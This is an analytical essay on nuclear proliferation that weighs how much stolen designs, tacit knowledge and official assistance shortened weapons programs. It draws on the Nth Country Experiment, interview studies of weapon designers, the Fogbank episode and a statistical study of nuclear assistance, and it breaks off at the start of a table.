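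Kemp concluded from this that nearly every state could make a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. The work required tools that were the best available in the 1950s but ordinary by the 1980s. He thought the hard part was running a research program, and he named Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by their own institutions.

He has good evidence that a small group of engineers can build a basic centrifuge, but not that the group can have weapon-grade uranium in two years. A team with a working machine still has to make many more, link them together and keep them running. In 1960 Union Carbide warned that nobody was known to have run even two together. In 1964, after its own team had done so, it still thought that an industrial country with American knowledge would need five years to reach weapon-grade uranium. Developing the machine may therefore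 have been less than half of the work, and a stolen machine design could have saved only part of that.

The phrase "without outside help" also needs qualifying, because many of the later programs began from someone else's tested design. Zippe published a report on his Virginia work, and copies reached laboratories in several countries. Union Carbide had a little more than the report, because people from the company toured Zippe's laboratory in July 1960, before its own work began later that year. Zippe himself, however, went back to Germany once the US government classified the research. The 15 months are therefore the time well-equipped engineers took to build on a simple design that already worked.

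Export controls could still delay a program. Kemp accepts that technical barriers can worsen a weak state's internal problems. He was mainly disputing the belief, as Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) described it, that most countries can get a bomb only if they can import the equipment. The controls matter more for better centrifuges than for basic ones, and Khan's customers were trying to build better ones.

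### What Montgomery and Kemp disagree about

Montgomery (2005) argued in *Ringing in Proliferation* that Iran, North Korea and Libya had been unable to shorten their development times significantly because they lacked tacit knowledge. He wrote before anyone knew how two of the four programs would turn out. He recommended pressuring suppliers such as Pakistan, since customers who cannot manage alone will keep returning to them for help. Kemp holds that the necessary skill is ordinary engineering, so cutting off the supplier will not stop a determined state for long.

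Montgomery's account fits Libya well, as well as the eight years in which Iran had parts but no cascade. It fits North Korea less easily. Montgomery had listed North Korea among the countries unable to benefit, but a few years later it was making its own centrifuges, apparently without a supplier, since the network had collapsed by 2004. Lack of skill also slowed Iran much less once its engineers had learned, and the country went from its first cascade to thousands of machines in under two years.

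The small teams support Kemp's argument, but they mostly worked in countries with good universities and workshops, and they built simple machines. Khan's customers had neither advantage. Montgomery points out that governments that doubt their own engineers are also the most likely to buy technology from others, so a simple comparison between buyers and independent developers will make buying look more harmful to a program than it was. Wood, Glaser and Kemp record in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that Iraq turned Khan down while Iran and Libya bought from him, but Iraq's refusal does not show that it was more skilled.

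Montgomery and Kemp agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Montgomery's best evidence that the theft slowed Pakistan is Kemp's comparison of six years with two, and Kemp agrees that Libya was unable to use what it bought. Both accounts imply that a stolen design can lead a program into harder work than it would otherwise have chosen. Urenco's engineers could build a demanding machine because they had the suppliers, tools and experience it required. Pakistan had none of these and might have done better with a simpler, less capable one.

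Montgomery's claim that the network slowed proliferation overall rests on detection as well as skill. Because the customers all used similar parts, intelligence agencies learned what to look for, and when they exposed the supplier they exposed the buyers too. This helped opponents delay or end programs. A country that stole a design without being noticed would still face the technical difficulties but not this interference, so the delays in Iran and Libya may overstate how long such a country would need.

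Before it dealt with Khan's centrifuges, Libya came close to the case that would best separate the two views, a weak state trying to build a simple machine with a capable teacher. It told the IAEA that a foreign expert had worked on a centrifuge there from the early 1980s until 1992, and that it still had no working machine when he finished. Libya achieved less in that decade with an expert than Union Carbide did in 15 months. That counts against any view in which engineering skill is available everywhere, and almost as much against the view that Libya mainly lacked someone to pass on what the drawings left out.

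## An experiment, an interview study and a lost recipe

It is hard to tell how much of each centrifuge program's delay came from missing skill and how much from bad parts, low priority or foreign interference. The American nuclear weapons complex provides clearer evidence because it had money, good staff and all the fissile material it needed. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory tested what beginners could do with published documents alone. A study published in 1995 drew on interviews with experienced designers about what such documents leave out. In the 2000s the US government had to relearn how to make a material it had once produced.

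### The Nth Country Experiment

After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country", the next state to get the bomb. Livermore wanted to know whether such a country's physicists could design a bomb without secrets. In the spring of 1964 it asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates and knew little about nuclear weapons, to try. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) dates the experiment from May 1964 to April 1967.

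The physicists had to design a militarily significant weapon that a small country could build in small numbers. They could use unclassified publications, the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because its members feared giving hints through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

Livermore expected the work to take a year. The physicists had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and finished their final draft report in December 1966, after 31 months. According to the National Security Archive, which published the declassified records, the project took "three man years". The three physicists were assigned to it for a combined total of at least six years, so on average they spent half their time or less on it. A full-time team might therefore have finished in about half of the 31 months.

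Dobson and Selden learned whether their design would work only after their last briefing on it. Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, a veteran Livermore weapon designer, then told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. A State Department notice from the time also called the design workable.

Outsiders cannot check this verdict because the Department of Energy has withheld the report's main conclusions, its technical appendices and most of its account of the design. It has also withheld the list of publications used, so outsiders cannot tell whether the physicists depended on one unusually revealing document. The department also removed the details from one appendix's discussion of "possible security leak[s]" at the laboratory and in print.

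If the verdict is right, it limits the value of a stolen design, because the theft cannot save more time than the recipient would need to produce a comparable design alone. The Soviet Union made the plutonium parts for its first bomb 47 months after starting its crash program, and China produced enriched uranium nine years after deciding to build a bomb. A team as productive as Livermore's, starting when either program did, would have finished its paper design more than a year before the material was ready, so stealing the design would have saved it some work but no time. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* similarly concludes that the limiting factor was fissile material rather than scientific know-how.

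Livermore's cost estimates support the same conclusion. Livermore expected plutonium production to be the main expense of an Nth country's weapon, typically $60 million for the plants and about $10 million a year to run them. The running costs included several hundred salaries, whereas the design had needed three physicists working part-time.

But the experiment is weaker evidence of how useful Klaus Fuchs's papers were in 1945. By 1964 the physicists had a large published literature on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors, much of which had not existed when Fuchs was spying. They also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible. A stolen design saves less work when more of the science behind it has been published, so the same papers might have saved a great deal of design work in 1945 and very little in 1964.

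Frank said at a briefing that the three physicists were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs, and suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it. But they made the task harder than necessary by choosing a difficult kind of bomb, partly because they found it more appealing. They admitted that they could have designed a simpler kind "much sooner". Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that a real government might have cared more about quick results.

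The most serious limitation is that nobody built the weapon. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had explosives plants, workshops and test facilities. A real program has to create these and then get the parts to work as designed. Khariton's team needed more than three years for this even with the American plan, though it had no reason to hurry because the plutonium wasn't ready.

A country with only a paper design also can't be sure that it will work. The Livermore physicists believed their design was credible without a test, but it took an expert with access to secrets to confirm this. An Nth country would have had no such expert to ask, and would have had to risk scarce plutonium on its own judgement. Stealing a design that had already been tested successfully would remove much of that risk, even if it didn't let the country make its first attempt any sooner.

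### What designers said they could not write down

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi studied people with far more experience, interviewing nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and specialists in the computer models that designers use. The two researchers had no security clearance and discussed only unclassified matters, so they asked how people designed weapons rather than about the designs themselves.

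Their interviewees repeatedly mentioned "judgment", a feel for what would work and for when to distrust a computer model. One designer said that even the most modern models left out major pieces of physics. Another said that tests almost never matched the predictions exactly, and that an explosion within 25 percent of the predicted size counted as a pretty good result. Newcomers learned judgment by working beside senior colleagues, who also reviewed their proposals. Interviewees thought that a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

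One designer tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". This is the study's most direct evidence that written instructions are not enough, but "too dynamic" is ambiguous. He may have meant that the knowledge could not be put into words, or only that it changed faster than he could write it down. Constant change would be a smaller problem for a thief, who needs only one working version.

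The designers said much the same about manufacturing. In the words of one source, "Documentation has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication", and production workers learned to fill in what the documents left out. Factories also had to ask the laboratories whether nicked or scratched parts were still usable. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers answered 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon.

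MacKenzie and Spinardi then looked for the same pattern in the history of other countries. They reasoned that if tacit knowledge matters, each new country should have to recreate it, even with a design to copy. By their estimate, every later program took longer than the Manhattan Project, including two that set out to copy its plutonium bomb. They concluded that these programs were more like reinvention than copying.

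Britain is one of their best examples. Its scientists had left their written records behind at Los Alamos, but they compiled a working manual from memory, with a good deal of help from Fuchs. They hoped this would spare them "all the laborious Los Alamos work". A November 1944 plan had allowed for fewer than 400 staff for all of Britain's atomic research, but by the start of 1952 there were more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The team knew what parts the American bomb had, but its members had not worked on every part and often did not know how the Americans had made them. They ended up changing the design twice.

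China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design that had worked in a test, but American officials said the Pakistanis took several years to master part of it. One official remarked that a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Iraq bought modern equipment and computer programs and searched the published literature thoroughly. By 1991 its designers had produced at least five designs, each better than the last, but none was ready to build. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a shortage of people with the necessary skills, which Iraq could not buy from suppliers.

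#### Reasons for doubt

The designers had a motive for stressing judgement. Many of them opposed a complete ban on nuclear testing, and a good argument against a ban was that weapons could not be trusted without tests and experienced people to interpret them. They may also have wanted to protect their jobs. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise both possibilities and reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favored a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and that the computer specialists, who might have been expected to praise their models, did not claim that models were enough. This is a reasonable answer, although people on both sides of the argument had spent years acquiring these skills.

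More importantly, nearly all the interviewees had worked on advanced weapons, which had to be small and light and so left little room for error. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote a source who thought that "much of the physics of nuclear weapons is quite forgiving" when the weapon is basic and large. A first bomb clearly does not require the ten years of training. Nobody had designed a nuclear weapon in April 1943, and Los Alamos tested one 27 months later.

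The record of first tests is also a problem for their argument. If tacit knowledge were essential and hard to recreate, countries without it should have had early failures. But the first tests by other countries all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept as evidence against a strong version of their view. Most later countries also moved from a first atomic test to a first hydrogen bomb test faster than the United States, which took seven years. By MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates, the Soviet Union took four years, Britain five, China three and France eight. The Soviet Union was still faster than the United States if its 1955 test is counted as its first true hydrogen bomb. Knowing that such a bomb was possible no doubt helped the later countries, but their speed also means that people can recreate a difficult technology quickly if they have that knowledge and some related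 experience.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is the weakest part of the historical evidence, because most of these programs had to produce their own fissile material while they designed the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this and say it rules out any conclusion of the form "It takes x months or years to design a nuclear weapon". The Soviet and British designers seem to have spent the last months of their programs waiting for plutonium, so the length of those programs is a poor measure of how much time the design work needed.

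The evidence about labour is better, because waiting for plutonium doesn't explain why so many people had to repeat so much work. Khariton said that Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work". He had an interest in saying so, but the growth of the British staff supports his claim. Missing tacit knowledge therefore seems to have created much more work for the copying programs. Whether it also delayed them depends on whether design was holding them up, which the interviews can't establish.

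MacKenzie and Spinardi were mainly interested in disarmament. They argued that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for perhaps two generations, the tacit knowledge would die out and the weapons would in a sense be "uninvented". Ritchie (2023) takes up this idea in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* and counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. The United States has since accidentally tested the idea on a small scale.

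### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead that the US Navy carries on submarine missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s, and the facilities that produced it closed in the 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American warheads, began a program to refurbish the W76 and found that it needed more Fogbank.

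The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later investigated what went wrong. Its report, *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), found that NNSA had kept few records of how it made the material and that almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. NNSA knew from the start that this was one of the program's greatest risks. It planned to build a new Fogbank plant early, practice in a small pilot plant that had survived, and look into a substitute.

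The new plant was due to open in March 2005, which would have given the staff two years to relearn the process, but it opened about a year late after a dispute over safety rules. NNSA stopped using the pilot plant in 2003 because it had moved the money to other warheads. When work resumed there in 2004, the staff learned that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality, but they did less of this work than planned. NNSA had dropped the idea of a substitute in 2000, confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. An agency review of an earlier refurbishment had already warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong.

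In March 2007 the staff found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort called Code Blue did not fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million.

| Spending caused by the Fogbank problems | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Solving the production problems | 22 |
| Developing a substitute material | 23 |
| Keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby | 24 |
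| Total | 69 |

The year-long delay often blamed on lost knowledge of how to make Fogbank seems to have come from opening the plant late. NNSA had allowed 30 months between opening the plant and finishing the first warhead. The plant opened about 12 months late and the warhead was 12 months late, so the interval was still about 30 months. GAO notes that the two delays match almost exactly. Relearning the process therefore took roughly as long as NNSA had expected.

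This supports GAO's view that bad management caused much of the trouble. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a group that favors reducing nuclear arsenals, also objected when a newspaper took the delay as a sign that the United States was losing its technical expertise. But the schedule had to include two years of practice because knowledge had been lost. A plant with its old staff and good instructions would presumably have needed much less practice.

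In August 2009, NNSA defended itself in answers that the same Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published, saying that such problems were normal when starting to produce a complex material, that retirements had made them worse, and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. Los Alamos published its own account of the recovery that year. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* summed up the explanation in that account as "It's the impurity, stupid!" The group was arguing against people who had used the loss of Fogbank to make the case for designing new warheads. It concluded from the episode that the government only had to give the work more emphasis.

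If the original workers did not know that the impurity mattered, even a complete record of what they thought they were doing would have left it out, and talking to the retired staff might not have helped either. A process can work for reasons that nobody involved has noticed, and then stop working when somebody changes a supplier or cleans an ingredient more thoroughly. This differs from the usual idea of tacit knowledge, in which an expert has a skill but can't describe it.

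Fogbank is still weaker evidence than it seems about what a thief could do with good documents. NNSA had few records, so its troubles do not show that full records would have been inadequate. In other respects it was much better placed than a thief. It had a pilot plant, old warheads containing the original material, three weapons laboratories to call on, and known requirements to test new batches against. Its 30 months is therefore too long an estimate for a recipient with excellent documents and probably too short for one without these other advantages.

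NNSA began developing the substitute for Fogbank in March 2007 and expected to approve it by the end of 2009, less than three years later. GAO describes the substitute as cheaper and easier to make than Fogbank. If the agency had kept working on it from 2000, it might never have needed to recover the old process, much as Pakistan might have done better with a simpler centrifuge than the one in its stolen drawings. But developing a substitute is not always quicker. In the same years, NNSA tried to develop a replacement for a material in another weapon, the B61 bomb, and could not produce it. It met its schedule only because it could reuse old material and had fewer bombs to refurbish.

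### Why these findings are compatible

Livermore's beginners succeeded in under three years, while designers at the same laboratory said that a newcomer needed five years just to become useful. The two periods refer to different jobs. The beginners had to produce one design that would probably explode, and any limit on its size was loose enough to allow a bomb delivered by truck. A working designer had to help make compact weapons that would perform reliably after years in storage. NNSA's struggle to make one material, despite having far more people and money, doesn't undermine the beginners' result, because they didn't have to make anything.

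| | Task | Test of success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nth Country Experiment | A bomb design on paper | Experts' opinion | 31 months, part-time |
| Training a weapon designer | Judging advanced, reliable weapons | Nuclear tests and review by colleagues | 5 to 10 years |
| Fogbank | Making a material again in quantity | Usable batches and a finished warhead | About 30 months after the plant opened |

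Frank saw no conflict between the experiment and the need for skill. When he introduced briefings on the experiment's success, he also argued against the popular belief that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper. Stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, he said, but most technical people would think it much harder to transfer "knowledge and understanding". He thought three good physicists could work out most of what the blueprints contained, but neither they nor a thief would then know how to build the bomb.

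The years it takes to train an expert in advanced weapons matter little for a first bomb. The paper design matters somewhat more, but a capable team can work it out while it waits for material. Production is most likely to determine when the bomb is finished, so stolen information about production could save the most time. But this information is also the most likely to be incomplete, because factory workers fill gaps in the instructions without recording how, and may not know why their process works.

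## Kroenig's statistical study of nuclear assistance

Kroenig, a political scientist then at Georgetown University, tried to compensate for the small number of programs that received help by comparing nearly every country in the world. His 2009 article found that states with outside help on the hardest parts of a bomb program were several times more likely to acquire a bomb. Converting that difference in likelihood into years saved requires assumptions beyond his results.

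### What he counted as help

The data set has one entry for each country in each year from 1945 to 2000. The main models use 5,901 of these entries, covering 156 countries. For each entry, Kroenig recorded whether the country acquired a nuclear weapon that year. He counted a country as acquiring one when it first exploded a nuclear weapon or, if it did not test at once, when it first assembled one it could deliver.

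Kroenig calls the relevant help "sensitive nuclear assistance." A state receives it when another state helps it design or build nuclear weapons, gives it a significant quantity of weapons-grade fissile material, or helps it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Help with reactors, uranium prospecting, scientific exchanges or missiles does not count. Kroenig required at least two sources for each case. He codes assistance as yes or no, and once a state has received it, the code stays yes in every later year, even if the supplier ends its help, as the Soviet Union did in China.

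Twelve states qualify. All of them received help with reprocessing, so the fourth column of the table lists only what they received besides that.

| Recipient | First help | Supplier | Other help | First weapon by 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | Enrichment | 1964 |
| Israel | 1959 | France | Weapon design | 1967 |
| Japan | 1971 | France | | |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | Enrichment, weapon design | 1990 |
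| Taiwan | 1975 | France | | |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | | |
| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | Enrichment | |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | | |
| Iran | 1984–95 | China, Pakistan | Enrichment | |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | | |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | Enrichment, weapon design | |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | Enrichment | |

Three of the nine states that acquired weapons in this period had received help: China, Israel and Pakistan. The other six were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, India and South Africa. North Korea's first test came in 2006, too late to count, so it appears in the data as a recipient that had not yet acquired weapons.

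### How a Cox model works

The twelve recipients account for 197 country-years, counted from the year each first received help until it had a weapon or the data ended. Three of them acquired weapons, or about one for every 66 country-years. The remaining 5,704 country-years contain six acquisitions, or about one for every 951. By this rough comparison, the rate was about 14 times higher with help than without it.

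This figure is a crude hazard ratio, which is the hazard in one group divided by the hazard in another. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, define a hazard as the rate at which an event is expected to happen in the next small interval of time. The hazard covers only those who have not yet had the event, so a country leaves the comparison once it has a bomb.

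The crude figure doesn't account for the fact that recipients also tended to be more industrialized, or that nobody received help before 1958. Kroenig therefore used a Cox proportional-hazards model, a standard method in medical trials, which works a little like a lottery. Each time a state acquires a bomb, it wins a draw among all the states that don't yet have one. Every state without help holds one ticket, and every state with help holds a larger or smaller number. The method finds the number that best explains who won the draws. Other characteristics, such as industry, also change how many tickets a state holds.

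In 1964, for example, China and Israel were the only states that had received help but didn't yet have a bomb. Suppose 100 other states had neither, and one state was going to get the bomb that year. If help made no difference, the chance that it would be China or Israel was 2 in 102, or about 2 percent. If help made a state eight times as likely to get the bomb, China and Israel would each count as eight states, and the chance would be 16 in 116, or about 14 percent. China got the bomb, which favors the larger effect.

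The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain built their bombs before any state on the list had received help, so those three cases offer no comparison between states with and without it. The estimate of the effect of help therefore rests on at most six other acquisitions, three of them by states that had received it.

### What he found

Kroenig first ran the model with help as the only variable. He then added measures of income, industry, rivalry with other states, alliance with a nuclear power, democracy and trade. Finally, he repeated the analysis with only the 18 states that two other political scientists, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, had listed as having weapons programs.

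His models produce a coefficient for each variable, and raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of that coefficient gives the hazard ratio. For the 18 states, the coefficient is 1.478, so the hazard ratio is 4.38. The standard error, a measure of uncertainty, is 0.694. The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the coefficient, from 0.118 to 2.838, which corresponds to hazard ratios of about 1.1 to 17. The intervals in the table below are calculated the same way from his figures.

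| Comparison | Countries | Hazard ratio | 95% interval | Increase in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states, help only | 156 | 27.7 | 4.3 to 179 | 2,670% |
| All states, with other variables | 156 | 8.1 | 2.3 to 28 | 711% |
| States with weapons programs, with other variables | 18 | 4.4 | 1.1 to 17 | 338% |

The estimate shrinks as the comparison becomes fairer. Most of the 28-fold difference disappears once the model controls for industry and the other variables. The estimate falls again among states that were all trying to build a bomb, probably because states that received help were more likely to want one. The last row is the most relevant to time saved, because help can only speed up a program that exists. It is also the least certain, because its interval includes both trivial and enormous effects.

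Even these wide intervals may be too narrow. The model in the second row estimates nine coefficients from at most nine acquisitions, and statisticians usually want several events for each coefficient.

Industrial capacity had a larger effect than nuclear assistance. Kroenig treats a state as industrial if it makes its own steel and can generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. Across all states, passing this threshold multiplied the hazard by about 31, while assistance multiplied it by eight. He concludes that the spread of nuclear weapons depends more on which states are able to build them than on which states want them.

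Kroenig's models multiply the effects of assistance and industrial capacity, so assistance raises the hazard by the same factor whether or not the recipient is industrial. If absorptive capacity matters, assistance should help recipients with capable engineers more than others. His models have no term to test this, and three successful recipients would be too few to test it anyway.

He also tested separately for the effect of help with research or power reactors, which he had not counted as sensitive assistance. States that received this help were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, although the result was statistically significant in only some versions of the model. He suggests that some states gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for civilian technology, as the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty was meant to encourage.

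### Whether the recipients would have succeeded anyway

The states that get help may also be the ones most likely to succeed without it, as the Chinese and Israeli cases suggested. If Kroenig's models don't control for what makes these states more likely to succeed, they will overstate the effect of help.

The recipients were unusual. They were above Kroenig's industrial threshold in 75 percent of their country-years, compared with 23 percent for other countries. They had at least one long-running rival in 76 percent, compared with 27 percent for other countries.

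Kroenig used matching as his main way to account for differences between countries that received help and those that did not. For each country-year with help, he used a computer to find the most similar country-year without it, based on income, industry, rivals, alliances, democracy and trade. He dropped the unmatched country-years and ran the Cox model on the remaining 280, which came from 48 countries. After matching, 75 percent of country-years with help and 73 percent of those without were above the industrial threshold, and 77 and 74 percent, respectively, had a rival. The comparison therefore no longer depended on assumptions about how an industrial state with enemies differs from a poor state at peace.

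Matching raised Kroenig's estimate, and he writes that help increased the risk by more than 1,200 percent in the matched sample. His published coefficient of 2.552 implies a slightly smaller increase of 1,183 percent, or a hazard 12.8 times as high. He infers that the unmatched analysis had, if anything, understated the effect of help. But the interval for the matched result runs from 1.7 to 96 and contains the entire unmatched interval, so the two estimates are largely consistent. He presents matching only as an extra check, because methodologists dispute how to use it on data that follow the same countries over many years.

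Matching also can't account for whether a state wanted a bomb, because the variables don't include it. At least 30 of the 48 countries in the matched sample were not among the 18 with weapons programs, so some recipients that were trying to build a bomb were probably paired with similar states that were not. The 18-state analysis avoids this problem but doesn't use matching, so neither analysis compares assisted programs with similar unassisted ones.

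Kroenig offers a further defence in a companion study, where he found that the supplier's strategic position was the most important influence on who received help and found no support for economic motives. If France helped Israel because of France's own quarrels, and not because Israel was already close to a bomb, then the help was partly a matter of luck for Israel. That would make it fairer to compare states that received help with states that did not, because the recipients would not simply have been the stronger candidates.

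This defence is only partly convincing. Kroenig thinks suppliers are more likely to help a state that shares an enemy with them or that they could not invade, but both conditions are also characteristics of the recipient. His rivalry variable accounts for some of this, but it treats all states with at least one long-running rival alike, however dangerous that rival is.

Unmeasured differences can distort the estimated effect of assistance even if suppliers choose recipients at random. Bartlett and colleagues illustrate this with an invented medical trial in which half the patients carry an undiscovered genetic risk. The treatment halves the death rate both for carriers and for everyone else. Because it keeps more carriers alive, after a few years high-risk patients make up a larger share of the treated survivors than of the untreated survivors, and the treatment appears less effective than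 it is.

Something similar could happen with bomb programs. If the most capable recipients finish early and leave the comparison, the remaining recipients will make help look less effective than it is. The data are also biased in the other direction. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain left the comparison before anyone received help, so recipients were never compared with three of the strongest programs. Bartlett and colleagues note that such distortions are smaller when the event is rare. Getting a bomb is rare among the 156 countries but common among the 18 that were trying, so the distortions are larger in the analysis of those 18, which matters most here.

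### How much depends on three countries

Kroenig tested his result in several other ways. He changed the dates when states that did not test early were assumed to have acquired weapons. He dropped the control variables one at a time, across dozens of models, and added his measure of help to two earlier statistical studies of proliferation. The estimated effect of help remained positive and statistically significant in all of these tests. The result also held when he removed China, Israel or Pakistan.

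The result did not hold when Kroenig removed any two of the three states that received help and then acquired a bomb. He considers this unsurprising, since only one such state remains. That is fair, but it means the study depends on the same few histories that are hard to interpret one by one, and a different judgement about two countries could change the conclusion.

Pakistan is the most doubtful of the three. The count for Pakistan starts in 1974, with French help on reprocessing, and the data don't include the centrifuge drawings Khan stole, so any contribution from the drawings is attributed to official assistance.

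Secret transfers could also be missing from the list. Kroenig replies that they usually become known within a few years. This is probably true of plants, which are large and need foreign suppliers. It is less certain for documents, since Seborer's spying at Los Alamos took about 70 years to become public.

### Plants, designs and stolen papers

The study cannot separate the effect of information from the effect of equipment, which matters here because a stolen document is very different from a finished plant. All twelve recipients had help with reprocessing, and the three that received a weapon design also had help with plants.

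Two of the three states that received a weapon design (Israel and Pakistan) acquired weapons by 2000, compared with one of the nine that did not. This is weak evidence that designs matter a great deal, because Libya's design came with equipment that it could not use, and suppliers probably gave designs to the states they most wanted to succeed. With only three cases, one different outcome would also greatly change the comparison.

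Official help also gave recipients advantages beyond saved design work. Kroenig reports that Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant they were helping with was fully working. Suppliers with a strategic motive have often charged little or nothing. Help can also leave other governments too little time to object. By the time American intelligence understood how far Israel had got with French help, the United States had few ways left to stop it. The hazard ratio combines all these advantages, but a thief with a set of documents would get the full benefit of only the saved design work.

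Kroenig's yes-or-no measure also gives very different amounts of help the same weight. Iraq and Taiwan count as recipients, like Israel, although he describes their help as slight. If slight help does little, including it lowers the estimated average effect, and help like France's to Israel may have had a larger effect than that average suggests.

The definition of assistance excludes espionage. The Soviet Union therefore counts as unaided, although it tested a copy of the American bomb. Britain also counts as unaided, although its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. These classifications matter less because both countries built their bombs before the first case of official help, so neither could count as evidence against the effect of such help. But if the data had counted stolen designs as help, the Soviet Union would have been another success for the helped group, and the hazard ratio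 would probably have been higher. The ratio isn't evidence that theft works better or worse than official assistance.

### Why the result is not a number of years

Help can raise the hazard ratio by making more programs succeed, without making any finish sooner, so a ratio of 4.4 doesn't necessarily mean that a program with help finishes in less than a quarter of the time. For example, if one in ten programs would succeed without help and four in ten with it, all in their tenth year, the hazard in that year would be 10 percent without help and 40 percent with it. The hazard ratio would be 4, even though help saved no time.

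Kroenig's outcome combines the two effects, since a state that doesn't acquire a bomb in a given year may be slow or may never succeed. The second possibility matters in his data because nine of the twelve recipients and at least half of the 18 states with programs had no weapon by 2000.

The Cox model also does not specify how the chance of success changes over time. In the lottery, it uses the order of the draws and who was in them, but not the time between them. If every draw had come five years later with the same states holding the same tickets, the hazard ratio would be identical. *Treatment effect measures for culture conversion endpoints*, a paper on tuberculosis trials, similarly warns that a ratio above 1 implies faster recovery but does not measure the time saved.

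People also often mistake hazard ratios for ratios of overall risk, as Dumas and Stensrud (2025) point out in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*. By 2000, 3 of the 12 recipients had acquired a bomb (25 percent), as had 6 of the other 144 countries (about 4 percent). Recipients were therefore six times as likely to have acquired one, whereas the hazard ratio with no other variables in the model was 28.

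### A conversion under one assumption

An estimate in years requires a guess about how a program's chance of success changes as it ages. A common choice is the Weibull distribution, in which a single number, *k*, sets the pattern. If *k* is 1, a program that has not yet succeeded is as likely to succeed in its tenth year as in its first. If *k* is 2, its chance per unit of time rises in proportion to its age, and if *k* is 3, in proportion to the square of its age.

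With a Weibull distribution, a hazard ratio translates directly into a ratio of times. Jachno, Heritier and Wolfe (2021), in *Impact of a non-constant baseline hazard on detection of time-dependent treatment effects*, give the relation between the two coefficients: the one for the hazard equals minus the one for time, multiplied by *k*. It follows that

time ratio = (hazard ratio)^(−1/*k*)

For the 18 states with weapons programs and *k* = 2, the time ratio is 4.38^(−1/2) = 0.48. A program that would have taken ten years without help takes 4.8 years with it. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *k* and for both ends of the 95 percent interval.

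| *k* | Years with help, instead of 10 | Years saved | Years with help, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 0.6 to 8.9 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 2.4 to 9.4 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 to 9.6 |

The same statistical result can therefore mean a saving of nearly eight years or of less than four, depending on a number that the Cox model does not estimate. At the weak end of the interval, the saving is between about five months and a little over a year.

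A *k* of 1 is hard to believe, because no program can finish in its first year when its plants take several years to build. The five programs compared earlier took between 4.0 and 9.8 years by their main dates, and a *k* of about 3 would produce roughly that much variation. But all five succeeded, and including programs that dragged on without success would lower *k*. With a *k* of 3, help saves 39 percent of the time, which is within the range of the estimates for Soviet spying. The agreement is probably a coincidence, since the 39 percent is for help with plants and the Soviet estimates are for stolen papers.

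The table also assumes that help arrives on the first day. Most recipients had already been working for some time when help came, and it can shorten only the time that remains. If *k* is 1 and help arrives four years into a program that would have needed six more on average, those six years become 1.4. The whole program then takes 5.4 years, compared with 2.3 if help had arrived on the first day.

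Kroenig also fitted Weibull models as a check and reports that the results were "virtually identical", but he does not give *k*. He put his data online, so another researcher could estimate it for the 18 states. That estimate would narrow the range in the table but would still tend to overstate the years saved, because a Weibull model assumes that every program succeeds if it continues long enough. If help saved a program from permanent failure, it would appear in the results as having sped that program up.

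## Studies that find help did not speed programs up

Kroenig's study links official help to a higher chance of getting a bomb, but it does not directly measure how long a program takes. Montgomery and another political scientist, Jacques Hymans, have written about program length, and both doubt that outside help shortens it much. Other researchers have studied whether civilian nuclear cooperation leads countries to start or complete bomb programs. People often cite their findings in arguments about how much help speeds programs up, although neither outcome measures speed.

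### Later programs took longer and failed more often

Hymans (2012), in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, compared 17 programs, using a list adapted from the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way. He included only countries whose leaders had decided to pursue a bomb. He measured the time from that decision to the first successful test, to the first working weapons if there was no test, or to the date the country gave up. The last column of the table, which is not from Hymans, applies Kroenig's dates for official help to Hymans's programs.

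| Program | Start | Years | Outcome | Years with official help |
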